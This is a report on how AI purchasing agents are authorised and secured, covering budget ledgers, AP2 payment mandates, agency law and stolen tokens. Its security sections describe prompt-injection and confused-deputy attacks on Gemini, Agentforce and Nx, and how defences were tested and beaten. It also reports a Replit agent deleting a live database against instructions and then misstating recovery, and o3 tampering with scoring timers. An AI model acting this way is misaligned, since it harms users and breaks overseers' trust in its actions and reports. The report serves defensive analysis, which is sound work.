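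The agent could give each sub-agent €10,000 instead, but then one may run short while the other has money left. If the chairs cost €12,000 and the desks €3,000, the chair sub-agent can't buy the chairs even though the whole purchase is €5,000 under budget. The suppliers would also have to trust the purchasing agent to split the money correctly, because a supplier that sees one grant can't tell how many others there are.

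A shared counter solves both problems. Every order draws on the same €20,000, and the counter rejects any order larger than the remaining balance. But it must check the balance and deduct the order in a single step. If €5,000 is left and two €4,000 orders arrive together, software that first reads the balance and later subtracts may read €5,000 for both and approve both orders, €8,000 in total.

Blackburn and colleagues prevent this in their Provable Authority protocol with atomic reservation, which means that the ledger checks and sets aside the money in one indivisible step. In their example, two $4,000 payments arrive when an agent has $5,000 left for the month. The ledger handles them one after the other, so one succeeds and the other fails for lack of funds. Their agent may not delegate further, but the same mechanism works for the two sub-agents if both draw on the director's €20,000:

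| Order | Left before | Result | Left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, €5,000 | €20,000 | Reserved | €15,000 |
| Desks, €5,000 | €15,000 | Reserved | €10,000 |
| Chairs, €5,000 | €10,000 | Reserved | €5,000 |
| Chairs, €4,000 | €5,000 | Reserved | €1,000 |
| Desks, €4,000, sent at the same moment | €1,000 | Refused | €1,000 |

The ledger also needs a counter for each sub-agent's €15,000 limit, and an order must fit within every counter above it. In this example, the chair sub-agent has spent €14,000, so it could order at most another €1,000 under either limit.

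After reserving the money, the Provable Authority system issues a credential that works once, for one exact payment, and expires within minutes. If the connection fails after the agent sends the payment, the protocol requires the system to find out whether it went through before trying again, since a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. The paper gives no measurements, so it does not show how fast the ledger would be with thousands of agents.

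A supplier can check an AIP token without contacting anyone, but a shared counter has to be reachable for every order, so purchasing stops if the counter is down. The check can also come too late. If suppliers deliver on credit and the firm checks its counter only when it pays the invoices, the sub-agents may already have ordered €30,000 of furniture. To prevent this, the firm would have to reserve the money before each sub-agent sends an order, or suppliers would have to ask for proof of a reservation before accepting one.

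*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also points to the need for a record of what agents have already done. It surveys systems that track shared limits and past actions. One of them, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session along with its budget. Its guarantee depends on admitting requests one at a time, as Blackburn and colleagues' ledger does.

### Instructions that are hard to make formal

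An instruction like "book something sensible for the Lisbon trip" does not specify what the agent may book. A price limit would exclude an extravagant hotel but not a cheap one 40 kilometres from the meeting. Precise limits can also fail to capture what a person meant. If a director sets a limit of €5,000 per order so that she can review large purchases herself, an agent could stay within it and still buy a €12,000 machine without her review by splitting the purchase into three €4,000 orders.

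She may also be unable to list the permissions in advance. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it discovers what it needs along the way. Some researchers therefore let the agent propose a plan first and then grant only the permissions that plan requires. This narrows the agent's authority, but somebody has to decide whether the plan is good, and the agent needs new permission whenever the plan changes.

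Hardt's protocol records the person's intent in a "mission", a prose description that the person approves at the start. In his example, the agent plans a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of "around $5k" and must propose an itinerary before booking. The person server keeps the exact text and puts its digest in later tokens, so nobody can substitute a different mission. When the agent needs access to something new, it has to explain why. The person server can then compare the request with the mission and with everything the agent has done so far, and question the agent or the person if something looks wrong.

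The suppliers never see the mission. They enforce their own precise rules, while the person server handles judgement calls, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. People have tried before to express such judgements in a form that every company's software could evaluate. Hardt argues that these attempts failed because the companies could not agree on what the permissions meant.

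The judge can be the traveller or an AI model acting for her. A person can get tired of approving requests, and an AI judge can be fooled. Either way, the explanation comes from the agent making the request, and if a web page has planted instructions in that agent, the agent may give a persuasive reason for a bad booking. A mission's list of approved tools offers little protection because the protocol does not enforce it.

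Zhou and Zhang suggest a useful limit, which is that such context may help an agent decide how to use its authority but should not create new authority. If the director tells her agent to send a report to the auditor, the agent can get the auditor's address from a trusted staff directory. But a note in the report requesting a copy for someone else does not give the agent permission to send one.

Blackburn and colleagues combine judgement with fixed limits by letting each agent act alone within a set range. Their example agent may pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. It can prepare a payment to a new vendor or for a larger amount, but people authorised to approve the payment must confirm its exact details. Their approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's limits. For the Lisbon trip, the director could let her agent book any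 hotel in the city under €200 a night and have it show her any other option before booking. The agent might still choose a noisy hotel, but a three-night stay would cost her less than €600.

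## Purchases and contracts signed by agents

A shop that gets an order from the finance director's agent may never have dealt with either of them. It has to decide whether to ship the goods, and judge whether it can keep the money if she later denies ordering them. Payment companies have designed several schemes to help shops decide, but contract and payment law still determine who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

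### One purchase through AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, specifies the signed documents that accompany an agent's purchase. Suppose the director asks her agent for four chairs at €120 each and stays at her screen to approve the order. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent finds the chairs and assembles a basket with the shop.
2. The shop signs the checkout, a document that lists the items and the €480 total.
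3. The agent drafts two mandates, which are AP2's form of delegation credential. The Checkout Mandate is for the shop, and the Payment Mandate is for the companies that move the money. Both contain the same digest of the signed checkout.
4. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software and not a language model, shows her the mandates and obtains her approval and a signature.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as the company behind her digital wallet. The provider checks it and returns a payment token, a stand-in for her card number that works only for this purchase.
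6. The agent gives the shop the Checkout Mandate and the token. The shop compares the digest with the checkout that it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout before charging her.
7. The shop issues a receipt for the checkout and the processor issues one for the payment. Each receipt contains a digest of the mandate it answers.

If the agent changes four chairs to forty after the buyer approves, the basket's digest no longer matches and the shop must refuse the order. The payment companies need to see only the digest, not the basket itself. AP2 requires the shop to use a signature method with some randomness, so two identical baskets produce different digests. Otherwise a payment company could request the same four chairs from the shop and confirm what the buyer had bought by comparing digests.

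In step 4, AP2 accepts a signature made with either the director's own key or a key held by a trusted company that provides the agent. The company's signature is weaker evidence if the director accuses the company of misreporting her approval.

She can also let the agent buy while she is away. She approves "open" mandates in advance, which might allow it to buy four chairs from any of three shops, at up to €130 each, until Friday. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds suitable chairs, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents both sets. The shop and the credential provider check the purchase against her limits. AP2 does not yet cover passing a mandate to another shopping agent.

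If forty chairs arrive anyway, an investigator can recompute each digest and trace the receipts back through the mandates to the basket the shop signed. AP2 doesn't specify how long the parties must keep these records, how an investigator obtains them or how to resolve a dispute. The records also can't show why the agent chose those chairs. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues warn in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) that false product information can shape the basket before anyone signs it.

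### Mandates used twice

The first version of AP2 did not require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used, so a mandate could be reused. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the way agents work. An agent whose connection drops may send the same mandate again, or several copies of the agent may send it at the same time. A thief could also copy a mandate from a debugging log.

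Many shops share a payment processor, and the protocol left each company to check that a mandate reaching the processor was for the shop requesting payment. If nobody checked, an attacker could also redirect a mandate for chairs to a different merchant.

Lan's team, who work at eBay, propose a verifier that stands between the agents and the shops and makes two further checks:

- **Context.** The mandate includes a digest of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The verifier computes the digest again from the request it has received, and rejects the request if the two differ.
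- **Single use.** Each mandate contains a number that works once. The verifier looks the number up and marks it as used in one indivisible step, much as the ledger in Blackburn and colleagues' design reserves money. If two copies arrive together, only one passes.

The verifier can delete a number once its mandate has expired, so the memory it needs depends on how many mandates arrive each second, not on how long it has been running. If mandates lasted five minutes and 10,000 arrived every second, it would have to store about 3 million numbers.

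In simulation, the verifier stopped every attack and rejected no honest requests, while a comparison system that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks. The comparison system was bound to fail, since it lacked the two checks that the attacks were designed to test. Lan and colleagues also found that the two checks stop different attacks, so a payment company needs both. The checks are fast, taking about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second.

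Single use can cause problems for honest agents, because the verifier marks the number as used before it forwards the request. If the shop's system then crashes, the agent can't simply try again and may need a new mandate.

AP2's second version, released in April 2026, added defences against replay. It also forbids agents from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule works only if the agent obeys it, and the specification treats agents as potential attackers, so the companies checking mandates still need their own record of what they have accepted. Aviv and colleagues rate the severity of replay at 6.3 out of 10 when one agent handles the purchase and 6.7 when several can send the mandate at once. Both scores are medium and assume no added protection.

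### How other schemes divide the work

Before a shop considers an order, it has to decide whether to admit the agent to its website at all. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with this by adding a register of approved agents to Web Bot Auth, the scheme in which operators sign their agents' web requests. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare, an infrastructure company that filters traffic for websites, checks a visiting agent for a shop:

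1. The agent's developer registers with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory.
2. The agent signs its request. The signed data include a start and end time, a number it has not used before, and a tag that says whether it has come to browse or to pay.
3. Cloudflare fetches the key from the directory, or uses a stored copy, and checks the times and the tag. It rejects the request if it has recently seen the same number.
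4. Cloudflare verifies the signature, and the shop's own rules determine what the agent may do.

According to VentureBeat, the agent can also send payment details and data showing whether its customer already has an account with the shop. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* claims that a valid signature ensures the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. But whether the source is trustworthy depends on how well Visa vetted the agent before listing it. The signature also doesn't show that the director approved buying four chairs, so a shop could use Visa's scheme to admit the agent and an AP2 mandate to accept its order.

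Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signed request but has its own directory. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects a chatbot to a shop's checkout. In OpenAI's first version, the shopper pressed a "buy" button in ChatGPT and confirmed the order. ChatGPT then passed on a token valid for one merchant and one amount, according to CX Network's *ChatGPT's "Instant Checkout" lets shoppers buy inside chat*. The token prevents the shop from charging more than the shopper agreed to. But it is not her cryptographic signature on the list of items, so if she disputed what she had ordered, the shop would need OpenAI's record of what she saw and confirmed.

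### How much agents actually buy

Companies have announced many partners for agent purchases but few transactions. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October 2026 and expected to double the number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive said agent purchases would remain "very small" relative to the business through the next year.

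In November Visa extended its preparations for payments by AI agents in Asia and the Pacific to more than 50 companies that handle payments for shops, and to some shops. FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026) describes their work as assessing existing systems, running trial transactions and finding problems, including how to identify a trustworthy agent.

Agents made 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value, according to research that Mastercard cited in July, so the average agent purchase was about half the size of the average online purchase. Hobart-Williams doesn't break these shares down by scheme, so they don't show how many purchases used signed mandates or registered agents. Mastercard said in September 2025 that it would enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by the holiday season, but a cardholder can be enabled without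 ever using an agent to buy anything. Mastercard has since reported a US launch, first transactions in New Zealand and pilots in several other markets.

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues reported that they could find no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they had to build their own.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol reached shoppers first, through Etsy sellers in ChatGPT in autumn 2025, but OpenAI soon moved away from that feature, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI announced its replacement on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), and only Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. The agent fills in a shop's ordinary payment page with a token from the card network, and the user approves each purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to let users set a spending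 limit and delegate purchases in advance, but they cannot do so yet, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026).

Caution about delegating in advance is reasonable, because agents are still unreliable at shopping. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks that required them to find out what a customer needed and to buy nothing if no product fitted. The models failed 42.8% of runs overall, and the best model failed 17.8%.

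### When an agent's order binds its principal

Suppose the director tells her agent in a chat to spend no more than €5,000, and it orders €12,000 of chairs. At least in the United States, she can't escape the contract merely because software placed the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

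It is harder to decide whether a principal is bound when an AI agent does something the principal forbade. When a human assistant does this, the established doctrine of apparent authority binds the principal if the other party reasonably believed that the assistant had authority and that belief came from something the principal said or did. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as a legal agent. A court would therefore have to apply apparent authority by analogy, or treat the act as the principal's own because the principal used the program.

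Either approach probably binds her to the €12,000 order if the shop could not have known about the chat. They may lead to different results if the shop received a signed mandate stating her €5,000 limit. The shop could then hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend €12,000. This is a good argument for putting limits in the mandate and not just in the chat, but there is no settled rule on this for AI agents.

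Older cases about automated trading are of limited help. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules. But the people who train a language model have no particular chair order in mind, so a court would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at what the director knew when she gave the instruction.

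The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, proposed a more direct rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the rule attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional article would protect the director if she could not reasonably have expected the order and the shop knew or should have known that she did not expect it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

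In the EU, a qualified electronic signature, the kind with the strictest identity and security requirements, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a human can be the signatory, so organisations use electronic seals. If the director signed an open mandate with a qualified signature, it would count as a handwritten signature on the mandate. The agent's later signature on the final order would not have that status, though a court could still accept it as evidence. National contract law would determine whether the order binds her.

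### Who bears the loss

American law generally limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. In a 1991 case, Towers World Airways had let a man who maintained its leased jet buy some fuel on its card. Without permission, he also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. A federal appeals court held Towers liable because, by giving him the card, it had led sellers to believe that he could use it.

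An agent with a payment token and a private spending limit is in much the same position. The director could reply that the law refers to use by a "person", which software is not, but a court could conclude that she had used the card herself. If a consumer gives someone her debit card, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

Under EU payment rules, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, and a record that her credentials were used does not necessarily prove that she authorised it. Consumers also have eight weeks to reclaim some merchant-initiated payments that they authorised without an exact amount, if the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This right could cover a purchase under an open mandate, but a shopper who had signed a ceiling of €130 a chair would struggle to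 argue that €129 was more than she expected. Businesses can agree to give up several of these protections, so the director may not have them when she buys for her firm.

An agent can also stay within every limit and still buy chairs its user dislikes. Because the payment was authorised, the remedy is to return them. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. A firm has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

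Card networks add their own dispute rules through contracts with banks and shops. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's existing protections "for eligible disputes", but it doesn't promise a refund whenever an agent chooses badly. The shop handles returns and the card issuer handles disputes, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*. A business may have less protection if its agent pays by bank transfer, because under rules like New York's, a payment order that passes an agreed security procedure can bind the business even if nobody authorised it.

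The director might try to recover her loss from the company that operates the agent. A human assistant who exceeds her authority can owe compensation, but software has no money. The operator's terms of service may limit what it will pay, and courts have had few chances to rule on such terms in cases involving AI agents. In a related case in 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a seller's chatbot rather than a buyer's agent.

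## Wrong actions taken with valid credentials

A finance director's AI agent can hold a genuine key, present a mandate she signed, stay within every limit and still send her money to a thief. The bank can check that an order is authentic and permitted, but not why the agent placed it, so an attacker who can influence the agent's reasoning doesn't need to forge a key or a mandate.

### Prompt injection

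A language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate the two. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in what an agent reads. If a web page lists a thief's account as a supplier's new bank details and a purchasing agent uses it, the payment will carry the agent's genuine signature.

The planted text may take effect some time after the agent reads it. *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, an essay on credentials for agents, describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions for Google's Gemini assistant in a calendar entry. Gemini read the instructions when the user asked for a summary of the day, and it switched on devices in the home when the user later typed a message such as "thanks". The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed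 as high or critical.

Anthropic has tested such attacks on an agent that uses a web browser. Across 123 test cases in August 2025, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, in a different test. Even at 1%, an agent that reads 200 hostile pages has an 87% chance of being compromised at least once, assuming the attacks succeed independently (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

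### The confused deputy

Prompt injection often leads to an older failure, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records. A user without that permission told it to save output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records.

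In September 2025 the security company Noma showed how an outsider could make Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, leak customer records. The outsider puts instructions for the agent in a public enquiry form. When an employee asks the agent to deal with the enquiry, it follows those instructions, reading records the outsider cannot open and sending them to an outside web address. The agent could send data there because Salesforce's list of trusted addresses included one whose registration had lapsed, which Noma bought for $5. Noma rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10, and Salesforce has fixed it.

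A stricter check of the agent's identity would not have helped, because the right agent was working for the right employee. To refuse the request, the system would have had to detect that the form had prompted the agent to send the records.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one step of the attack ran through an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The exchange published its initial findings on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) give this sequence:

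- **June.** An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, Engineer A, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learnt who worked on the wallets.
- **September.** Engineer B, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a fictitious company and downloaded its "assignment" onto a work computer. The assignment contained malicious code.
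- **20 October.** From Engineer B's computer, the attackers used the internal AI tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. On A's they found a token that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems.
- **29 October.** They logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy their own software and ran a malicious script. Within four minutes, five wallets sent them 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

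*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a script targeted the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. A blockchain rejects any transfer without a valid signature, so the transfers in the hack must have had valid signatures.

It is unclear how the attackers abused the AI tool. They may have planted instructions in something it read, or they may have asked it for things that Engineer B was entitled to ask for. If the tool had access to machines that B could not reach, it was a confused deputy, but Binance's published findings do not establish that it did. In Binance's account, the attackers used the tool to get into two computers, then robbed the wallets nine days later with a stolen token. Constantin's article overstates the tool's role when it opens by saying that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets.

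In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues that the AI tool was the only new part of the theft. He describes the other steps as conventional, including the use of a deployment permission that he considers too broad. He also calls the theft the first large incident on public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. It is by far the costliest such incident, but an earlier one occurred in August 2025, when attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a widely used programming tool. The code made AI assistants already installed on victims' computers search for passwords and keys. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen secrets.

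### Permissions wider than the task

Excess permissions can cause damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, though he later did.

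Lemkin's ban was only text in the model's input, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test version would not have access to live data.

Users often have to set such limits themselves. In August 2026 Binance launched Agent OS, a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) lists the service as a potential source of harm because it has no built-in loss limits and relies on customers to cap a sub-account. A customer who sets no cap may give the agent access to far more money than its task requires.

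### Approvals obtained by deception or habit

Sometimes the person who approves an action is deceived, as Fideuram's chairman was. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, after tampering with the web page on which its staff reviewed transfers. The page showed a routine payment, but the data that staff signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Staff signed on separate hardware devices, but these displayed technical data that was hard to interpret, so staff relied on the page.

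People can approve a wrong action without being deceived if they have approval fatigue, the habit of approving frequent requests without reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Another Anthropic analysis from 2026 provides stronger evidence. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

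### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

An agent can also misuse its authority when nobody has deceived it. In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of research tasks, such as making a program run faster. In about 30% of runs the model cheated on the scoring, for example by tampering with the timer instead of speeding up the program. When the researchers asked it ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no every time.

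These were artificial tasks with automatic scoring, and o3 is now an old model. But a purchasing agent also works towards a measurable target. If the director tells it to cut the furniture bill by 10%, it might drop the warranties or choose a supplier that she stopped using because of how it treated workers. She would reject all of these orders, even though each one would fall within her limits on price, date and quantity.

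### What tests of the defences show

Zhou and Zhang describe Progent, a system that limits an agent's actions by checking each one it proposes against rules for the task. It requires approval before anyone loosens those rules. When its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41.2% to 2.2%.

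Rules of this kind can't stop an attacker who only needs an action that the task allows. For example, if an agent may pay any supplier, an attacker could get it to pay the wrong one. Zhou and Zhang also argue that tests should count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, not just what the agent did. An agent might resist every attack in a test but still have permission to delete the live database, which a better attack could later exploit.

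*From Persistent to Ephemeral* proposes keeping the user's credentials away from the agent. A separate program, the orchestrator, holds the credentials for each service, checks what the agent asks for and makes the call itself. Browsers treat login cookies in a similar way, attaching them to each request so that the web page never handles them. The agent gets a new identity for each task, which expires when the task ends. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a similar separation using existing standards, along with a way to withdraw a credential and everything derived from it at once.

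This could prevent attacks like the one through Nx, which collected secrets stored on programmers' computers. SUDP, another design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, is meant to stop a hijacked agent from misusing credentials it can't see. It ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation, and the program that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. There is little experimental evidence on how much harm any of these designs prevents.

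An approval can go out of date before the agent uses it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant has queued a report to send when the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws approval. A check made when the assistant queued the report would miss either change, so the system has to check again as it sends the report.

Such a check can also consider where the details of an action came from. In CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, the model plans from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The software then labels each piece of data with its source and checks a policy before every action. A policy could therefore let the agent enter an account number from a web page in a form but block a payment to that account. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, while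 an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL fails more tasks partly because some honest requests, such as "do what this email asks", require the agent to follow instructions in the material it reads.

The evidence that software can recognise or resist planted instructions is weaker. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

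**Confirmation on a separate device.** If the director approves payments on her phone, and the phone signs the details it displays, text planted in what the agent reads can't approve a payment for her, and malware on her computer can't change what the phone shows. This would have helped at Bybit only if the devices had displayed the transfer in words the approvers understood.

People also miss discrepancies they can read. In a 2008 experiment at Queensland University of Technology, participants used a simulated online bank that sent payment details to their phones for confirmation. Roughly a fifth approved the payment when much of the account number was wrong, and roughly three fifths did when only a small part was wrong. A verified company name is easier to check than a row of digits. Frequent requests also tire people, so a firm does better to require confirmation on a second device for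 new payees and large sums than for every routine purchase.

### What logs can add afterwards

When something goes wrong, investigators have to reconstruct who asked for what. The payment service may have recorded that an agent paid €5,000, and the supplier that an order arrived, but neither record shows what the director told her agent to do. An architecture draft submitted to the IETF argues that existing logs often capture isolated events and do not consistently show delegation, the user's intent or changes in authorisation. It proposes that each system produce its own records and pass along enough context for an auditor to connect them.

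The draft's ideas were on the programme of an exploratory session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November 2026. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session in May, but the IETF declined in July. The November agenda listed three uses: auditing for end users, for companies setting up cloud services, and for audio and text. It set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover and barred presentations of draft solutions, so a common standard is not yet close.

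Signatures can make a log hard to alter. Each entry includes a digest of the one before it, and the system signs the latest entry. If someone changes entry 12, its digest no longer matches the one in entry 13. Publishing the latest digest somewhere outside the operator's control stops the operator from quietly rewriting the whole log. Under another IETF draft, the user signs the scope, the time window and a digest of the operator's instructions before the agent starts, so the operator can't later claim that the user agreed to something else.

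None of this shows that the log is complete. If the agent places 41 orders and its software records only 40, all 40 entries will still verify. An auditor can find the missing order only in someone else's records, such as the supplier's receipts, and a supplier who was part of the fraud might not produce them. An accurate entry can also point to the wrong person. In the Binance theft, the attackers used Engineer A's credentials on Engineer C's computer, so a log of those identities alone would have implicated two of the victims.

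### Safety or blame

Sceptics can argue that signed identity mainly helps to decide whom to blame. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Identifying a culprit also doesn't undo the harm. The FBI and the US Secret Service named a North Korean group as the Binance thieves within days, an accusation North Korea rejects. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that by then the thieves had spent days swapping the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. By 3 November, Binance counted only about $2.85 billion as frozen.

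Better records of approval may even leave users worse off. A company that asks users to confirm every step collects signed proof that they agreed to whatever went wrong. If users have stopped reading the requests, the company has shifted the blame to them without making anything safer.

Separate credentials let a service restrict an agent or cut it off without locking out its principal. AsiaOne reports that during the theft, Binance had to build new procedures to revoke authorisations, which slowed its response. Blame can also prevent harm when it falls on someone able to act on it. An operator that expects to be held responsible for its agents' mistakes has a reason to test them, though a signed log does little to deter a foreign state's hackers.

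The second argument is stronger, but only where the relying party uses the identity to refuse some requests. Suppose an agent orders forty chairs when the director's mandate limits it to four. The supplier can prevent the mistake by checking the order against the mandate before shipping. If it only keeps the agent's signature on file, it will ship the chairs and know only whom to bill.

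## Stolen keys, weakened algorithms and revocation

A supplier that checks every order against the director's mandate will still ship to a thief who can produce a valid mandate. He might steal a key or a token, forge signatures without the key, or trick a help desk into registering his own key or an issuer into certifying it.

### Stolen tokens

In August 2025 attackers copied data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts using tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent. Drift answers visitors on a company's website and saves their details in the company's Salesforce records, so each customer had given it an OAuth token. Salesloft, which owns Drift, found that the attackers had been inside its account on the code-sharing site GitHub between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud servers and took the customers' tokens.

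Google's security researchers dated the copying to 8–18 August and estimated that it might have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security services. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and more keys. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

Passkeys would not have helped, because they protect only the login. Drift's tokens were bearer tokens, which Flanagan compares to cash.

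### Tying a token to a key

An OAuth extension called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, makes a stolen token useless on its own:

1. The agent creates a key pair and uses it to sign its request for a token. The authorisation server puts a digest of the agent's public key in the token.
2. Each time the agent uses the token, it signs a fresh proof. The proof contains the type of request, the address it is calling, the time, a number it has not used before and a digest of the token.
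3. The service checks that the key behind the proof matches the digest in the token. It then checks the signature, the address and the time, and can reject a number it has already seen.

A thief who copies only the token cannot sign the proof. A proof copied along with the token works only for the same address and for a short time, and it fails if the service keeps track of the numbers.

DPoP does not sign a request's content, but HTTP Message Signatures, which Web Bot Auth uses, can. Flanagan reports that in September 2026 the IETF's OAuth group discussed a proposal to tie tokens to keys in this way. Kasselman and colleagues describe a third kind of proof, for workloads, that can also include digests of other tokens to tie the agent's identity to one transaction. They note that one of SPIFFE's three credential formats is still a bearer token, so a company that adopts SPIFFE can remain exposed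 to this kind of theft.

Whether DPoP would have stopped the Drift attackers depends on where Drift kept its private keys. If the keys had been in the same database as the tokens, the attackers could have taken both. If the keys had been in hardware that signs with a key but never releases it, the attackers would have had to send every request through Drift's own servers, where Drift would have had a better chance of noticing them and could have shut them out.

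The Binance theft shows a similar limit. A token tied to a key in Engineer A's hardware would not have worked from Engineer C's computer, but the attackers had also compromised Engineer A's computer and could have used the token there.

### Expiry, status lists and online checks

The simplest way to withdraw a credential is to let it expire. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. At one request a second, a thief can make up to 3,600 requests with a stolen one-hour token and up to 300 with a five-minute token. But shorter lifetimes require agents to renew their tokens more often. The table assumes 10,000 agents, each making one request a second.

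| Method | Requests a thief can make | Load on the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Token valid for one hour | Up to 3,600 | About 3 renewals a second |
| Token valid for five minutes | Up to 300 | About 33 renewals a second |
| Online check of every request | Unlimited until someone revokes the token, then none | 10,000 checks a second |

An online revocation check works only after somebody notices the theft. If nobody notices for ten days, roughly as long as the Drift attackers were copying data, a thief can make 864,000 requests at one per second. A five-minute token expires even if nobody notices. But this doesn't stop a thief who can renew it, and the Drift attackers had also taken refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens.

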